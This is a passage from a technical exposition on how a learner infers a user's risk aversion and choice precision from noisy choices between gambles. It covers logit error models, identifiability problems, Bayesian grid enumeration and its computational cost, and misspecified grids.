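so the probability depends only on the difference in utility multiplied by the choice precision, β. The better option has a probability of 73% if the product is 1, 88% if it is 2 and 95% if it is 3. A user who gives matching answers 80% of the time on equally difficult questions would therefore be facing differences of about 2/β.

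Chen and Liu derive the formula by assuming that the user has a fixed expected utility for each option, plus a random error at the moment of choice, perhaps from mood, limited attention or a misreading of the question. The user picks the option with the higher total. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, the difference between two of them follows a logistic distribution, which gives the logit rule. The spread of the errors, σ, is 1/β. The Gumbel distribution is close to the normal one, with slightly heavier tails that allow for more odd behaviour, but it is useful mainly because it leads to a simple formula.

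Holt and Laury used a related rule that compares the ratio of utilities instead of the difference:

P(A) = U(A)^(1/μ) / [U(A)^(1/μ) + U(B)^(1/μ)].

This is the logit rule applied to the logarithm of expected utility, with β = 1/μ. At the estimated μ of 0.134, a user choosing between two options picks the one with 10% more expected utility about 67% of the time.

Since the effect of β depends on the unit of utility, a single β doesn't suit every exponent. The utility of $30 is 30 under an exponent of 1 but only about 2.3 under an exponent of 0.25, so one candidate would be nearly error-free and the other very noisy. The learner can avoid this by comparing certainty equivalents in dollars. A user whose certainty equivalent for the ticket is CE then takes a sure s dollars with probability

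P(sure sum) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s − CE)/k)),

where k is an error scale in dollars, and a larger k means less precise choices. This solves the problem of units, though the logit rule has other flaws that matter when the learner compares different exponents.

### Updating four candidates

Suppose the learner considers only four exponents, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and gives each a prior probability of one quarter. The user takes a sure $30 over the ticket.

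If the user never errs, the exponent must be below 0.58. This leaves the candidates 0.25 and 0.5, each with a probability of one half, and permanently rules out the other two.

Now suppose the user errs according to the logit rule with a scale of $10. If the exponent is 0.5, the ticket is worth $25, so the sure $30 is better by $5 and the user takes it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)), or 0.62. If the exponent is 1, the ticket is worth $50 and the user would take the $30 only by mistake, with probability 0.12. The four likelihoods add up to 1.93, and because the priors are equal, dividing each by this total gives the posterior.

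The learner next offers a sure $20, and the user picks the ticket. The likelihood is now the probability of picking the ticket, and the posterior from the first choice serves as the prior. For an exponent of 0.5, multiplying 0.32 by 0.62 gives 0.20. The four products add up to 0.48, and dividing 0.20 by that total gives a posterior of 0.42.

| Exponent | Value of the ticket | Probability of taking $30 | Posterior after the first choice | Probability of refusing $20 | Posterior after both choices |
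|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $6.25 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | $25.00 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| 0.75 | $39.69 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| 1 | $50.00 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.12 |

If the learner assumed that the user never made mistakes, the two choices would leave 0.5 as the only candidate, because a user with an exponent of 0.25 would have taken the $20. When the learner allows for mistakes, 0.5 is the most likely candidate, but its probability is still below one half. Allowing for mistakes slows learning, but it lets the learner recover from a wrong answer because no candidate's probability ever reaches zero. The order of the two choices does not affect the final result.

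The most probable candidate can change a lot when so few choices have been observed. After the first choice, 0.25 was the most probable because it gave that choice the highest probability, but the second choice cut the probability of 0.25 by more than half.

### Why the learner must infer precision as well

These results depend on the scale of $10, which the learner in the example assumed. With a scale of $2, the posterior probabilities after the first choice would have been 0.52, 0.48, 0.004 and almost zero, close to the error-free result. With a scale of $50, they would have been 0.31, 0.26, 0.23 and 0.20, hardly different from the prior. A learner that overestimates the user's precision will draw firm conclusions from mistaken choices, while underestimating it means learning too little from accurate ones.

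The user's choices also contain evidence about the scale. Suppose the user takes a sure $30 over the ticket, but then takes the same ticket over a sure $35. No exponent explains both choices without an error. If the learner considers scales of $3 and $30, and gives all eight combinations of scale and exponent the same prior probability, the two choices favour the scale of $30 by about 14 to 1, which is strong evidence that this user's choices are unreliable. The probabilities of the four exponents, which all started at 0.25, end up at 0.21, 0.28, 0.28 and 0.23, so the learner has found out almost nothing about the user's attitude to risk.

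Perfectly consistent answers are also evidence of how precise the user is. Suppose the user faces the offers of $30 and $20 seven times each, and always takes the $30 and refuses the $20. With the scale fixed at $10, the learner's probability that the exponent is 0.5 rises to about 96%. But a user with that exponent and scale would have only about a 0.1% chance of giving all fourteen answers. With a scale of $3, the chance would be about 9%, so the learner should conclude that the user is more precise than it assumed.

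Ignoring errors can also bias the estimate of risk aversion. Someone who tossed a coin for each row of the Holt and Laury list would make five safe choices on average, which corresponds to an r between 0.15 and 0.41 in the table. Errors therefore pull everyone's count towards mild risk aversion, even if they are indifferent to risk or strongly averse to it.

Larger stakes might also have moved subjects' counts away from five by making them more careful, even if their aversion to risk stayed the same. Holt and Laury gave this as one reason for including noise in their model. But extra care alone is unlikely to explain the size of the effect. The average count was 7.2 at 90 times the stakes and 5.3 for the same subjects at the original stakes. If the true count was 7.2 throughout, most of the original answers would have to be random. A person who tosses a coin for all ten rows has only about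 a 1% chance of never switching back from the risky option to the safe one, but 87% of the subjects never switched back.

For these reasons a learner usually treats each candidate as a pair of an exponent and a precision, and updates the probabilities of all the pairs together. To find the probability of a particular exponent, it adds up the probabilities of all the pairs that share that exponent.

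### Maximum likelihood and the posterior when choices are few

After the first choice in the four-candidate example, maximum likelihood picks an exponent of 0.25, although the posterior probability of that candidate is below one half. If the exponent could take any positive value, the estimate would be as close to zero as possible, because a lower exponent makes the ticket worth less to the user and so makes them more certain to take the $30. One ordinary choice would then imply that the user places almost no value on a 50% chance of $100. By contrast, the posterior average over the four candidates puts the ticket's value at about $20.

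When the scale is also unknown, maximum likelihood can fail on a short, consistent record. For a user who takes the $30 and refuses the $20, any exponent between 0.43 and 0.58 explains both answers perfectly if the user never errs. Maximum likelihood therefore drives the scale to zero, where all those exponents fit equally well. Chen and Liu prevent this by setting a minimum for the spread of the errors, which ensures that a best estimate exists. The estimate is unique only if the questions are varied enough to separate the utilities of all the outcomes. Chen and Liu assume only that utility is increasing, concave and not too steep, so their method has many more unknowns than a single exponent and needs a lot of data. In a simulation with suitably varied questions, the largest error in the estimated utilities, measured relative to the spread of the response errors, fell from 0.41 after 200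 questions to 0.15 after 1,000.

A posterior exists even after one choice, but it depends heavily on the prior. If the learner had started with probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1 instead of equal ones, choosing the sure $30 would have led to posterior probabilities of 0.20, 0.54, 0.24 and 0.03, making 0.5 the most probable value instead of 0.25. As choices accumulate, the likelihood outweighs any prior that doesn't rule out the true value, and both methods approach the same answer, provided the questions can reveal the parameters.

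Ten choices may be too few to estimate one user's parameters precisely. Bland (2026), in *Estimating my students' risk preferences in Stan*, asked students to divide an endowment of extra-credit points between a safe asset and a risky one in each of ten rounds, and estimated r and the choice precision together for each student. Such an allocation can in principle provide much more information than a choice between two gambles. When the risky asset is equally likely to triple the investment or return a fifth of it, a user with an r of 1 who never errs invests 37.5% of the endowment, and one with an r of 0.5 invests 75%. Even with ten of these allocations per student, the posteriors for individual students were wide.

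Two students invested everything in all ten rounds, and their estimates fell entirely in the risk-loving range. Their choices don't show that they were risk-loving, since even a slightly risk-averse student who made no mistakes would have invested everything each time. The prior may have contributed to these estimates, because the code for individual students centres r on about −0.7, although the post describes a prior centred on 0.27.

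The model fitted most of the other students badly, including two whose investments moved steadily in one direction as the risky asset's return rose. Under the logit rule, even an orderly pattern counts as noise if the formula can't reproduce it, so a low precision estimate may reflect a poor formula or a careless user. Bland concluded that a repeat of the exercise should use a different task or more than ten decisions.

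## When do different parameter values predict the same choices?

A parameter is identified if different values of it predict different choices, so that enough data can reveal it. If two values give every observed choice the same probability, the ratio of their posterior probabilities stays equal to the ratio of their prior probabilities, however many choices are observed. Whether a parameter is identified depends on the questions asked as well as the form of the utility function. For example, satiation points above the stakes on offer all predict the same answers, so the learner can only tell them apart by raising the stakes.

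Olschewski, Sirotkin and Rieskamp (2022), in *Empirical underidentification in estimating random utility models*, call a model identifiable if at most one set of parameters predicts any given behaviour. They call it empirically underidentified if different parameters predict behaviour so similar that no realistic amount of data could separate them. Empirical underidentification is milder than non-identifiability but more common.

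### Curvature against precision

Their example uses two questions from a set that researchers often use. The first is a choice between A, which has a 37% chance of paying 18 and otherwise pays 41, and B, which has a 2% chance of paying 8 and otherwise pays 56. The second is between C, which has a 76% chance of paying 27 and otherwise pays 47, and D, which has a 12% chance of paying 29 and otherwise pays 45. A risk-averse user with an exponent of 0.8 and a choice precision of 0.12 picks B 74% of the time and D 63% of the time. So does a risk-seeking user with an exponent of 1.2 and a precision of 0.0188. The predictions for the two users differ by less than one percentage point on each question, so the learner would have to repeat both questions thousands of times to tell the users apart.

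A higher exponent stretches the differences in utility, and a lower precision shrinks them. The two effects offset each other so well here because B and D have much higher average payoffs than A and C, and both users prefer them. We can therefore learn from their answers how reliable they are, but very little about their attitude to risk. A choice between a sure 50 and an even chance of 100 or nothing is more useful, because the two users prefer different options. With the same precisions, the first user takes the sure 50 about 59% of the time and the second about 42%. In simulations by Olschewski and colleagues, sets of questions on which plausible users disagree gave more accurate estimates than random sets or the usual ones.

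### Curvature against distorted probabilities

A user may turn down a gamble because extra money adds less and less utility, or because a 50% chance feels like less than 50%. If all the gambles are similar, the learner can't determine which reason applies.

Suppose that a user with power utility treats a probability p of the better outcome as if it were p^g, and gives the rest of the weight to the worse outcome. A ticket that pays a prize with probability p, and otherwise nothing, is then worth

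prize × p^(g/a).

Only the ratio g/a appears in this formula. A user with an exponent of a = 0.5 who does not distort probabilities (g = 1) values a 50% chance of $100 at $25. A user with a = 1 and g = 2 also values it at $25, and the two users agree on the value of every other ticket of this kind. However many such questions a learner asks, the answers can determine g/a but not a itself.

One gamble with two prizes is enough to distinguish the two users. The first values an even chance of $10 or $100 at about $43, and the second values it at $32.50. If the user will only face single-prize tickets, the learner doesn't need to know which description is right, because both predict the same choices. The difference matters when the learner applies the estimate to other gambles or to choices without risk.

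### More caution can predict more gambling

Under the logit rule, two different values of risk aversion can fit the same user's behaviour, even when utility has a single parameter and the learner knows the precision. For example, suppose a user with a precision of 100 and utility u(x) = x^(1−r)/(1−r), where r measures risk aversion, chooses between a sure $30 and an even chance of $10 or $100. The user is indifferent if r is about 1.08 and prefers the $30 if r is higher.

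| r | Value of the gamble to the user | Utility of gamble minus utility of $30 | Chance of taking the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $31.62 | 0.0527 | 0.99 |
| 2 | $18.18 | −0.0217 | 0.10 |
| 3 | $14.07 | −0.0020 | 0.45 |

The rule predicts that the user with an r of 3 will take the gamble almost half the time, even though this user values it at less than half of the sure sum. As r rises, the predicted chance of gambling falls to about 0.4% at an r of 1.38 and then climbs back towards 50%. A learner who sees the user gamble 10% of the time therefore can't tell whether r is about 1.13 or 2. Similarly, a frequency of 45% fits an r of either 1.08 or 3.

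Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, proved that this is a general property of random utility models, which, like the logit rule, put a random error on the utility of each option. Their theorem concerns pairs of gambles that risk aversion puts in order: users below some r prefer the riskier gamble, users above it prefer the safer one, and neither gamble is better for everybody. It assumes that

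- utility is of the power or exponential form, and users rank gambles by expected utility;
- the errors are independent, come from the same continuous distribution for every option, and do not change with r;
- all sums of money are at least 1 in the unit that the learner uses.

For every such pair there is then a level of risk aversion above which the chance of choosing the riskier gamble strictly increases.

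The proof uses the riskier gamble's expected utility minus the safer one's. The chance of choosing the riskier gamble depends only on this difference, so it falls with r only where the difference falls. The difference is negative for sufficiently risk-averse users, who prefer the safer gamble. But as r grows, the utility of every sum above 1 shrinks towards zero under these formulas, so the difference must rise towards zero.

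The third condition shows how much the predictions depend on the way the formula is written. The coefficient r has no unit, but the predicted frequencies depend on the unit of money. If the learner counts in hundreds of dollars, the sums in the example become 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and the differences at r = 2 and r = 3 become −2.2 and −19.7. The formula then predicts less gambling at r = 3 than at r = 2, as it should, because a higher r means more risk aversion. The change of unit alters only the hidden assumption about how error varies with r.

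Larger stakes make the problem worse under power utility. Apesteguia and Ballester show that as all payoffs grow in proportion, the turning point approaches the r at which the user is indifferent. Multiplying the stakes in the example by 100 moves it from 1.38 to about 1.2. The turning point can also lie well within the ordinary range of r. It is only 0.29 for a choice between an even chance of 3,850 or 100 kroner and an even chance of 2,000 or 1,600, which is a Holt and Laury question with larger payoffs.

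The turning point also limits how high estimates of r can go. Suppose the user refuses the gamble in the example every time. With the precision fixed at 100, the maximum likelihood estimate is 1.38, the value of r that makes refusal most likely, even if the user would refuse nearly any risk. Holt and Laury's ratio rule has a similar defect when utility is exponential. Allowing for distorted probabilities doesn't remove the problem either.

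### Moving the error somewhere else

Each of the main remedies replaces the assumption that users misjudge expected utility by amounts that don't depend on r. The table applies each remedy to the same choice. The precision differs between rows because error is on a different scale in each rule, so the useful comparison is how the chance changes from left to right across each row.

| Where the error enters | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 |
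|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, precision 100 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| The parameter r itself, precision 2.5 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Certainty equivalent, scale of $10 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Utility rescaled within the question, precision 10 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Apesteguia and Ballester recommend putting the randomness in the parameter. In their model, the user's r varies from one choice to the next, and the user picks the best option for the current r. The user gambles when the current r is below 1.08, so the probability of gambling must fall as the user's typical r rises. They prove that this holds for every ordered pair.

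Choices made at different prices can also reveal how risk aversion varies across a population. *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration* (Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle, 2021) studies households that choose an insurance deductible, the part of a loss that the household pays itself. At any given price, households whose risk aversion is above some cutoff want the lower deductible, and the rest want the higher one. The cutoff changes with the price, so the shares of households choosing each deductible at different prices reveal the whole distribution of risk aversion. This requires prices to vary independently of tastes, and by enough to move the cutoff across the full range of risk aversion.

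A model with a random parameter gives zero probability to any option that is worse at every r. This rules out mistakes such as taking the smaller of two sure sums, so modelers add a small fixed chance of picking the wrong option. With several random parameters, the learner also has to find the boundary in parameter space where the user is indifferent and calculate how much probability lies on each side. Conte and Hey report in *Rehabilitating the Random Utility Model* that this is often hard in practice.

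Placing the error on certainty equivalents assumes that people misjudge a gamble's worth by similar amounts of money, however risk-averse they are. Apesteguia and Ballester (2014) prove in *Discrete Choice Estimation of Risk Aversion* that, with this kind of error, different levels of risk aversion always predict different choice probabilities when one option is a sure sum. A sure $30 is worth $30 to everybody, so only the gamble's value changes with risk aversion. The updating of four exponents against a sure $30 and a sure $20 used errors of this kind, so no two exponents predicted the same choice probabilities. When both options are risky gambles with the same worst outcome, two levels of risk aversion can predict the same probability, because both certainty equivalents fall towards that outcome as risk aversion rises and the gap between them closes.

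The third remedy, from Wilcox's *Stochastically More Risk Averse* (2008), divides the difference in expected utility by the difference between the utilities of the best and worst outcomes in the question. In the example this gives 0.02, −0.24 and −0.40 for the three values of r, a steady decline. The remedy assumes that people judge utility relative to the range of utilities in the question, so adding an extreme outcome makes them less sensitive to everything else in it.

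Apesteguia and Ballester show that rescaling works when both gambles use the same three outcomes and one is a more spread-out version of the other, but that it can fail in other cases. In one counterexample, a gamble pays $0, $5, $10, $15 or $20 with chances of 10%, 30%, 20%, 30% and 10%, and the alternative is a sure $15. The gamble is worth about $8.50 to a user with an r of 0.5 and about $3.50 to one with an r of 0.9, yet with a precision of 10, the rescaled rule predicts that the first user gambles 10% of the time and the second 21%. Olschewski and colleagues found that rescaling improved estimates of choice precision but sometimes made estimates of risk preference worse.

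### How much the problem matters

Conte and Hey accept that the curve exists but argue that it doesn't prevent estimation, because several different questions can usually reveal both r and the precision, even though one question never can. The example supports their argument. An r of 1.13 and an r of 2 both predict that the user will take the gamble over a sure $30 about 10% of the time. But if the sure sum is $25, an r of 1.13 predicts that the user will almost always gamble, while an r of 2 predicts that the user will gamble only 18% of the time.

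Conte and Hey also tested this with a set of questions that 253 Danish adults had answered. Apesteguia and Ballester had used the adults' answers to estimate an average r of 0.66 with errors on utility and 0.75 with a random parameter. For the most risk-averse fifth of the sample, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. Apesteguia and Ballester took this gap as evidence that the usual model underestimates risk aversion. Conte and Hey simulated 1,000 sets of answers from each model and fitted both models to all of them. Each model recovered the true average from data it had generated, but not from the other model's data. The utility-error model gave 0.68 when the true average was 0.75, and the random-parameter model gave 0.70 when it was 0.66. We would therefore expect a gap in the Danish estimates whichever model was wrong, so the gap can't be used to tell which one is.

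Their argument that the curve reflects the preferences themselves is weaker. It relies on the difference in utility shrinking at high r, but utility has no natural unit, and counting money in hundreds of dollars makes the difference grow instead.

Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, measure the strength of a preference in money instead, and conclude that the criticism is right for some pairs of gambles and goes too far for others. For example, every risk-averse user prefers an even chance of $10 or $100 to a gamble that pays $10 half the time and otherwise pays $50 or $150 with equal chances. A user with an r of 1 values the first gamble about $2.20 more than the second. For a user with an r of 3, the gap is only eight cents, because this user cares about little except the risk of getting just $10, which is the same in both gambles. The more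 cautious user could reasonably choose almost at random. Rejecting every model that predicts this would leave only models that ignore how strong a preference is.

They therefore require the probability of choosing the riskier option to fall steadily as risk aversion increases only where a suitable risk premium, the money needed to make the worse option as good as the better one, rises steadily. Choices between a sure sum and a gamble qualify, and so do Holt and Laury's pairs under power or exponential utility. Models with errors on certainty equivalents always pass this test if utility is exponential. If utility is a power function, they pass only when one option is a sure sum, and they fail badly for some standard pairs of risky gambles. The usual model, with errors on expected utility, fails even this relaxed test, so its prediction that the user who is indifferent between the gamble and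 $14 will choose the gamble over $30 almost half the time is a real defect.

The amount of distortion depends on how the learner handles precision. Keffert and Schweizer estimated r separately for each person in the Danish data. When they forced everyone to share one error variance, the usual model's estimates fell in a narrow range. When each person had their own, most estimates agreed with those from the other models. The reason, according to Conte and Hey (2026) in *REDRUM*, is that a jointly estimated precision absorbs any change of scale that affects all the questions alike, so the estimate of r stays the same. Distortions return if questions on different scales share one precision, as might happen when a learner pools choices about lunch money with choices about savings. Giving each group of questions its own precision fixes this but adds another unknown.

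### Recovering utility from more and more choices

*Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that a learner's estimates can fail to approach the user's utility function as the number of questions grows, even if each estimate explains all the answers so far and the user's preferences have only one representation apart from the choice of zero and unit. For example, let u be the true function and let the learner's estimate after k questions be 1 + u/k. Each estimate ranks every gamble exactly as u does, but in the limit the function equals 1 everywhere and describes a user who is indifferent between all gambles. The paper's own example keeps the overall size of the function fixed throughout, so fixing the size is not enough to ensure that the estimates approach u.

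Setting the utility of the worst sum to 0 and the best to 1 rules out this sequence. Chambers and colleagues prove that, with this normalisation, utilities converge whenever the underlying preferences do, for a broad class of preferences over gambles on a bounded range of money. The class includes expected utility, with or without known probabilities. They also prove that preferences themselves converge as a suitable list of two-way choices grows, provided that the user answers without error, preferences are continuous and more money is never worse. The last condition lets the learner infer some comparisons without asking, and these constrain the fitted function between the questions asked so far.

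They also allow for mistakes, in a separate result about options described by d quantities, such as the amounts of d goods. The questions are random, and the learner picks the utility function that agrees with the largest number of answers. Under further conditions on the family of functions, the estimate converges to the truth, and with probability at least 1 − δ its error after n questions is at most

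C [K√(V/n) + √(2 ln(1/δ)/n)]^(1/D).

C and K are constants. V measures the family's flexibility. It is the largest number of questions for which every possible pattern of answers fits some member of the family. D is d if utility can't change too steeply, or 2d if multiplying all quantities by the same number doesn't change preferences. Halving this bound takes four times as many questions when D is 1 and 256 times as many when D is 4.

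The theorem doesn't require a formula for the user's errors, but the user must pick the better option with a probability that exceeds one half by some fixed margin, however close the options are. The logit rule violates this condition because its probabilities approach one half as the difference in utility approaches zero. People probably violate it too, because they contradict themselves most often when the options are close.

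### Utility against an unknown degree of rationality

All these results assume that the user tends to choose what is better. In 2018, Mindermann and Armstrong asked what an observer can learn without this assumption, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function, which serves as the utility function, and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases and errors. The observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation and has to infer the reward.

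For every reward, some planner would produce the observed behaviour, even if it is only a planner that ignores the reward and always behaves that way. More observation can't narrow down the reward, because the observer already knows all of the behaviour.

The usual way to choose between explanations that predict the same choices is to prefer the simpler one. Mindermann and Armstrong measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and find that some absurd explanations are very short. Examples are that a person wants nothing and acts by rote, or that they are perfectly rational and want only to do exactly what they do. Both are almost as short as a description of the behaviour itself, which any explanation has to contain in some form. A sensible account of the person's wants and weaknesses adds detail, so it is probably longer. Mindermann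 and Armstrong argue for this last step but do not prove it. The whole result also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible account is a single symbol.

A third rival to the sensible account, about as short as the original, is that the person wants the opposite and is systematically bad at getting it. For example, a user who takes $30 over $20 might like money and choose well, or hate money and choose badly. The logit rule has the same ambiguity because its probabilities depend on β multiplied by a difference in utility, so changing the sign of both leaves every prediction the same.

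A learner that assumes a power function with a positive exponent rules out the second story by requiring β to be positive. No observed choice could justify that restriction. Mindermann and Armstrong call such premises normative assumptions and argue that people must share many of them, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational. Their theorem is therefore not an objection to estimating an exponent from choices between gambles, but it does mean that a learner that loosens the choice rule to allow every possible bias cannot learn anything about utility.

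### What a choice rule adds

A learner can assume something about the user's errors without assuming a full formula for them. Suppose that 62% of the time, the user takes a sure $30 over a ticket with a 50% chance of paying $100. If the learner assumes only that the user is more likely to choose the better option, it can infer that the ticket is worth less than $30 to the user and that the exponent is below 0.58. If it assumes the logit rule with a scale of $10, it can infer that the ticket is worth $25 and that the exponent is 0.5.

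The extra precision comes from the scale. If the scale were $20 instead of $10, the ticket would be worth $20 and the exponent would be about 0.43. The learner can estimate the scale from answers to questions with other sure sums, and can reject a rule whose predicted frequencies don't match those answers. In simulations by Conte and Hey, the model that had generated the answers fitted them better on average than its rival. But two rules that predict the same frequencies on every question will fit equally well, so what the learner concludes the user wants will depend on which rule it chooses.

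## Why does listing every candidate stop being feasible?

Even when a user's choices contain enough information to identify every parameter, the learner still has to infer the parameters from them. The simplest method is enumeration, which lists every candidate set of parameter values and updates the learner's belief in each one, as in the earlier example with four exponents and two choices. Enumeration works with any utility formula and any choice rule, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

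### The procedure and its cost

Enumeration has four steps:

1. Pick k separated values for each of the d parameters and list every combination. Each combination is a candidate, and the grid has k^d of them.
2. Give each candidate a prior probability.
3. After each choice, apply Bayes' rule to every candidate, which means calculating the probability of that choice under each one.
4. To predict a new choice, average the candidates' predictions, weighted by their probabilities.

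The learner stores one probability per candidate and updates all of them after every choice. Memory therefore grows as k^d, and the time to process n choices grows as n × k^d. The table assumes 20 values per parameter, eight bytes per probability and a computer that updates 100 million candidates a second.

| Parameters | Candidates | Memory | Time per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 160 bytes | negligible |
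| 2 | 400 | 3.2 kilobytes | negligible |
| 4 | 160,000 | 1.3 megabytes | 0.002 seconds |
| 8 | 25.6 billion | 205 gigabytes | 4 minutes |
| 12 | 4.1 quadrillion | 33 petabytes | 1.3 years |

A computer 1,000 times as fast could handle only two more parameters in the same time, because each one multiplies the list by 20.

A longer list of candidates might not require many more answers from the user. If the user never errs and each question splits the remaining candidates in half, 35 answers are enough to single out one of 25.6 billion. The number of answers needed grows with the logarithm of the list's length, but the calculation grows with the length itself. Choosing questions that split the candidates well takes more calculation still.

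Realistic models soon reach these sizes. *A Bayesian Method for Characterizing Population Heterogeneity* (Stahl, 2018) uses three parameters just for choices between gambles with no losses: risk aversion, distortion of probabilities and choice precision. Adding a weight on losses and a discount rate for delayed payments would make five, and the model would still cover no attribute other than money.

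Restrictions on the parameters, such as requiring the weights in a weighted sum to add up to 1, can shorten the list. If each weight is also a multiple of 5%, there are only 231 combinations for three attributes and 888,030 for eight. But there are about 69 billion for 20 attributes, and steps of 5% are very coarse in that case because the average weight is only 5%.

Stahl's grid had 41 values for each of the three parameters, or 68,921 candidates. For 80 subjects who each made 100 choices, this meant calculating about 550 million probabilities, which an ordinary computer can do. Stahl also wanted to know how the parameters vary across the population. Enumeration can't be used directly for this, because each candidate would be a distribution over the grid points. A grid with four parameters and 50 values of each would have 6.25 million points, and allowing just ten levels of probability at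 each point would produce 10^6,250,000 candidates. Stahl instead calculated a posterior for each person and averaged them.

### How fine the grid has to be

A grid fine enough for ten choices may be too coarse for 1,000, because the posterior narrows as choices accumulate. Suppose the learner keeps offering sure sums close to what a ticket with a 50% chance of $100 is worth to the user, and the user errs according to the logit rule with a scale of $10. After n choices, the posterior standard deviation of the ticket's value is about 20/√n dollars, which is $2 after 100 choices and $1 after 400. If candidates are spaced one standard deviation apart, covering values from $0 to $50 takes about 25 candidates after 100 choices and 50 after 400.

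Four times as many choices require twice as many values of each parameter. With d parameters and n choices, the list of candidates has to grow in proportion to n^(d/2), so quadrupling the number of choices makes the list 16 times as long with four parameters and 256 times as long with eight. The learner also has to store every choice, because it must process them all again for each finer grid.

The 1/√n rate comes from the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which shows that with enough data the posterior is close to a normal distribution. As Bochkina (2022) explains in *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, the standard version requires that

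- the true value lies inside the range of possible values, not at its edge;
- a single value fits the user's behaviour best;
- the data carry some information about every parameter and every combination of parameters;
- the prior is continuous near the true value.

These conditions can fail in ordinary cases. For example, the posterior for a satiation point doesn't narrow if all the stakes are below it. If the user never errs, the range can shrink much faster than 1/√n. When each question halves the range, a grid would need twice as many points after every answer to keep up. With one parameter, the learner can store just the two ends of the range instead.

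*A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* reaches the same rate by counting the parameter settings that a learner could distinguish with n observations. For large n, their number is approximately

(n/2π)^(d/2) × ∫ √det I(θ) dθ.

I(θ) is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how strongly one observation separates θ from nearby values. A much finer grid would mostly add candidates that the learner couldn't tell apart. The formula requires conditions similar to the theorem's and far more observations than parameters, so it isn't a reliable guide for a learner with eight parameters and 30 choices.

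The learner can use fewer candidates by placing them where the posterior is high. *Enhancing Dynamical System Modeling through Interpretable Machine Learning Augmentations* (2024), a study of an industrial coating process, starts with an even grid and adds points near the peaks. *Efficient Amortized Bayesian Inference for Markov Random Fields via Gradient-Informed Grid Selection* (2026) builds a grid outwards from a likely peak, in directions that match the shape of the posterior. This second method would suit the long, thin regions of plausible parameter values that choices between flats tend to leave.

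A grid that follows the posterior still grows exponentially with d, though it need not grow with n. With five points in each direction, it has 390,625 candidates for eight parameters and 244 million for twelve. The learner also has to find the posterior's peaks before placing the grid, and a coarse first pass can miss a narrow peak.

### When the true value lies between grid points

Suppose the user's exponent is 0.6, so the ticket is worth about $31.50. The user picks the ticket over a sure $30, and a sure $35 over the ticket. Only exponents between about 0.58 and 0.66 predict both choices. If the candidates are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and the learner assumes the user makes no errors, the first choice rules out 0.25 and 0.5, and the second rules out 0.75 and 1. No candidate is left, even though the user made no mistakes and the formula is correct. This failure is at least detectable, because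 applying Bayes' rule would now require dividing by zero.

If the learner allows for errors, the problem is harder to notice. With a scale of $10 and equal priors, the two choices give the four exponents probabilities of 0.10, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.20. The ticket's average value under this posterior is about $33, close to the truth because the candidates on either side of 0.6 balance each other.

More data then makes the estimate worse. Suppose the user faces each question 100 times and errs with the same scale of $10, taking the $30 about 46% of the time and the $35 about 59% of the time. An exponent of 0.5 predicts 62% and 73%, while 0.75 predicts 28% and 38%. Neither is right, but 0.5 predicts the choices better, so they favour it by about 470 to 1. The learner becomes almost certain that the ticket is worth $25.

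This happens because each choice multiplies the odds between two candidates by the ratio of their likelihoods, and over many choices these ratios favour the candidate whose predictions are closest to the user's behaviour. The relevant measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ P₀(c) ln[P₀(c) / P(c | θ)],

where P₀(c) is the true probability of choice c and the sum runs over the possible choices. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves under general conditions that if the truth is not among the candidates, the posterior gathers around those with the smallest divergence.

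The closest candidate in this sense may not have the closest parameter value. An exponent of 0.62 is nearer to 0.5 than to 0.75, but a user with that exponent values the ticket at about $32.70. That is nearer to the $39.69 value for an exponent of 0.75 than to the $25 value for 0.5. If this user answered the same two questions repeatedly, the learner would settle on 0.75.

The problem remains even if the learner also infers the error scale. For the user with an exponent of 0.6, the best fit on this grid is an exponent of 0.5 with a scale of about $46 instead of the true $10, so the learner would conclude that a fairly careful user was careless. The learner can detect this mistake by comparing predicted and observed frequencies on each question, or by adding candidates between the existing ones and checking whether the fit improves.

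### Ranges that leave out the truth

Because a long list takes more computation, researchers may also be tempted to narrow a parameter's range. *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting using a Bayesian learning algorithm* describes a study of how much less people value money when they have to wait for it. The study's model had two parameters, the discount rate k and choice precision, and valued an amount A after a delay D at A/(1 + kD). For 15 of 35 patients in treatment for addiction, the researchers capped k at 0.1 "for computing efficiency", which affected the results because some of the estimates hit the cap.

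For the other 20 patients, the cap was 1. A patient with a k of 0.1 values a payment delayed by ten units of time at half its amount, and a patient with a k of 1 does so after a delay of one unit. Under the lower cap, the estimates for these two patients could both be 0.1. The researchers noticed the problem and also reported results without the patients whose estimates had hit the cap.

A posterior that has run into the edge of its range can look very precise, because the probability piles up on the last value. Wakker's power functions fitted to life spans failed in a similar way when the researcher allowed only positive exponents. One check is to widen the range and see whether the answer changes. Stahl's range for the distortion of probabilities already held 95% of the individual maximum likelihood estimates, and widening it hardly changed the posterior. With many parameters, though, widening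 the ranges makes the list of candidates grow quickly. Doubling every range at the same spacing multiplies the list by 8 for three parameters and by 256 for eight.

### Listing functions without a formula

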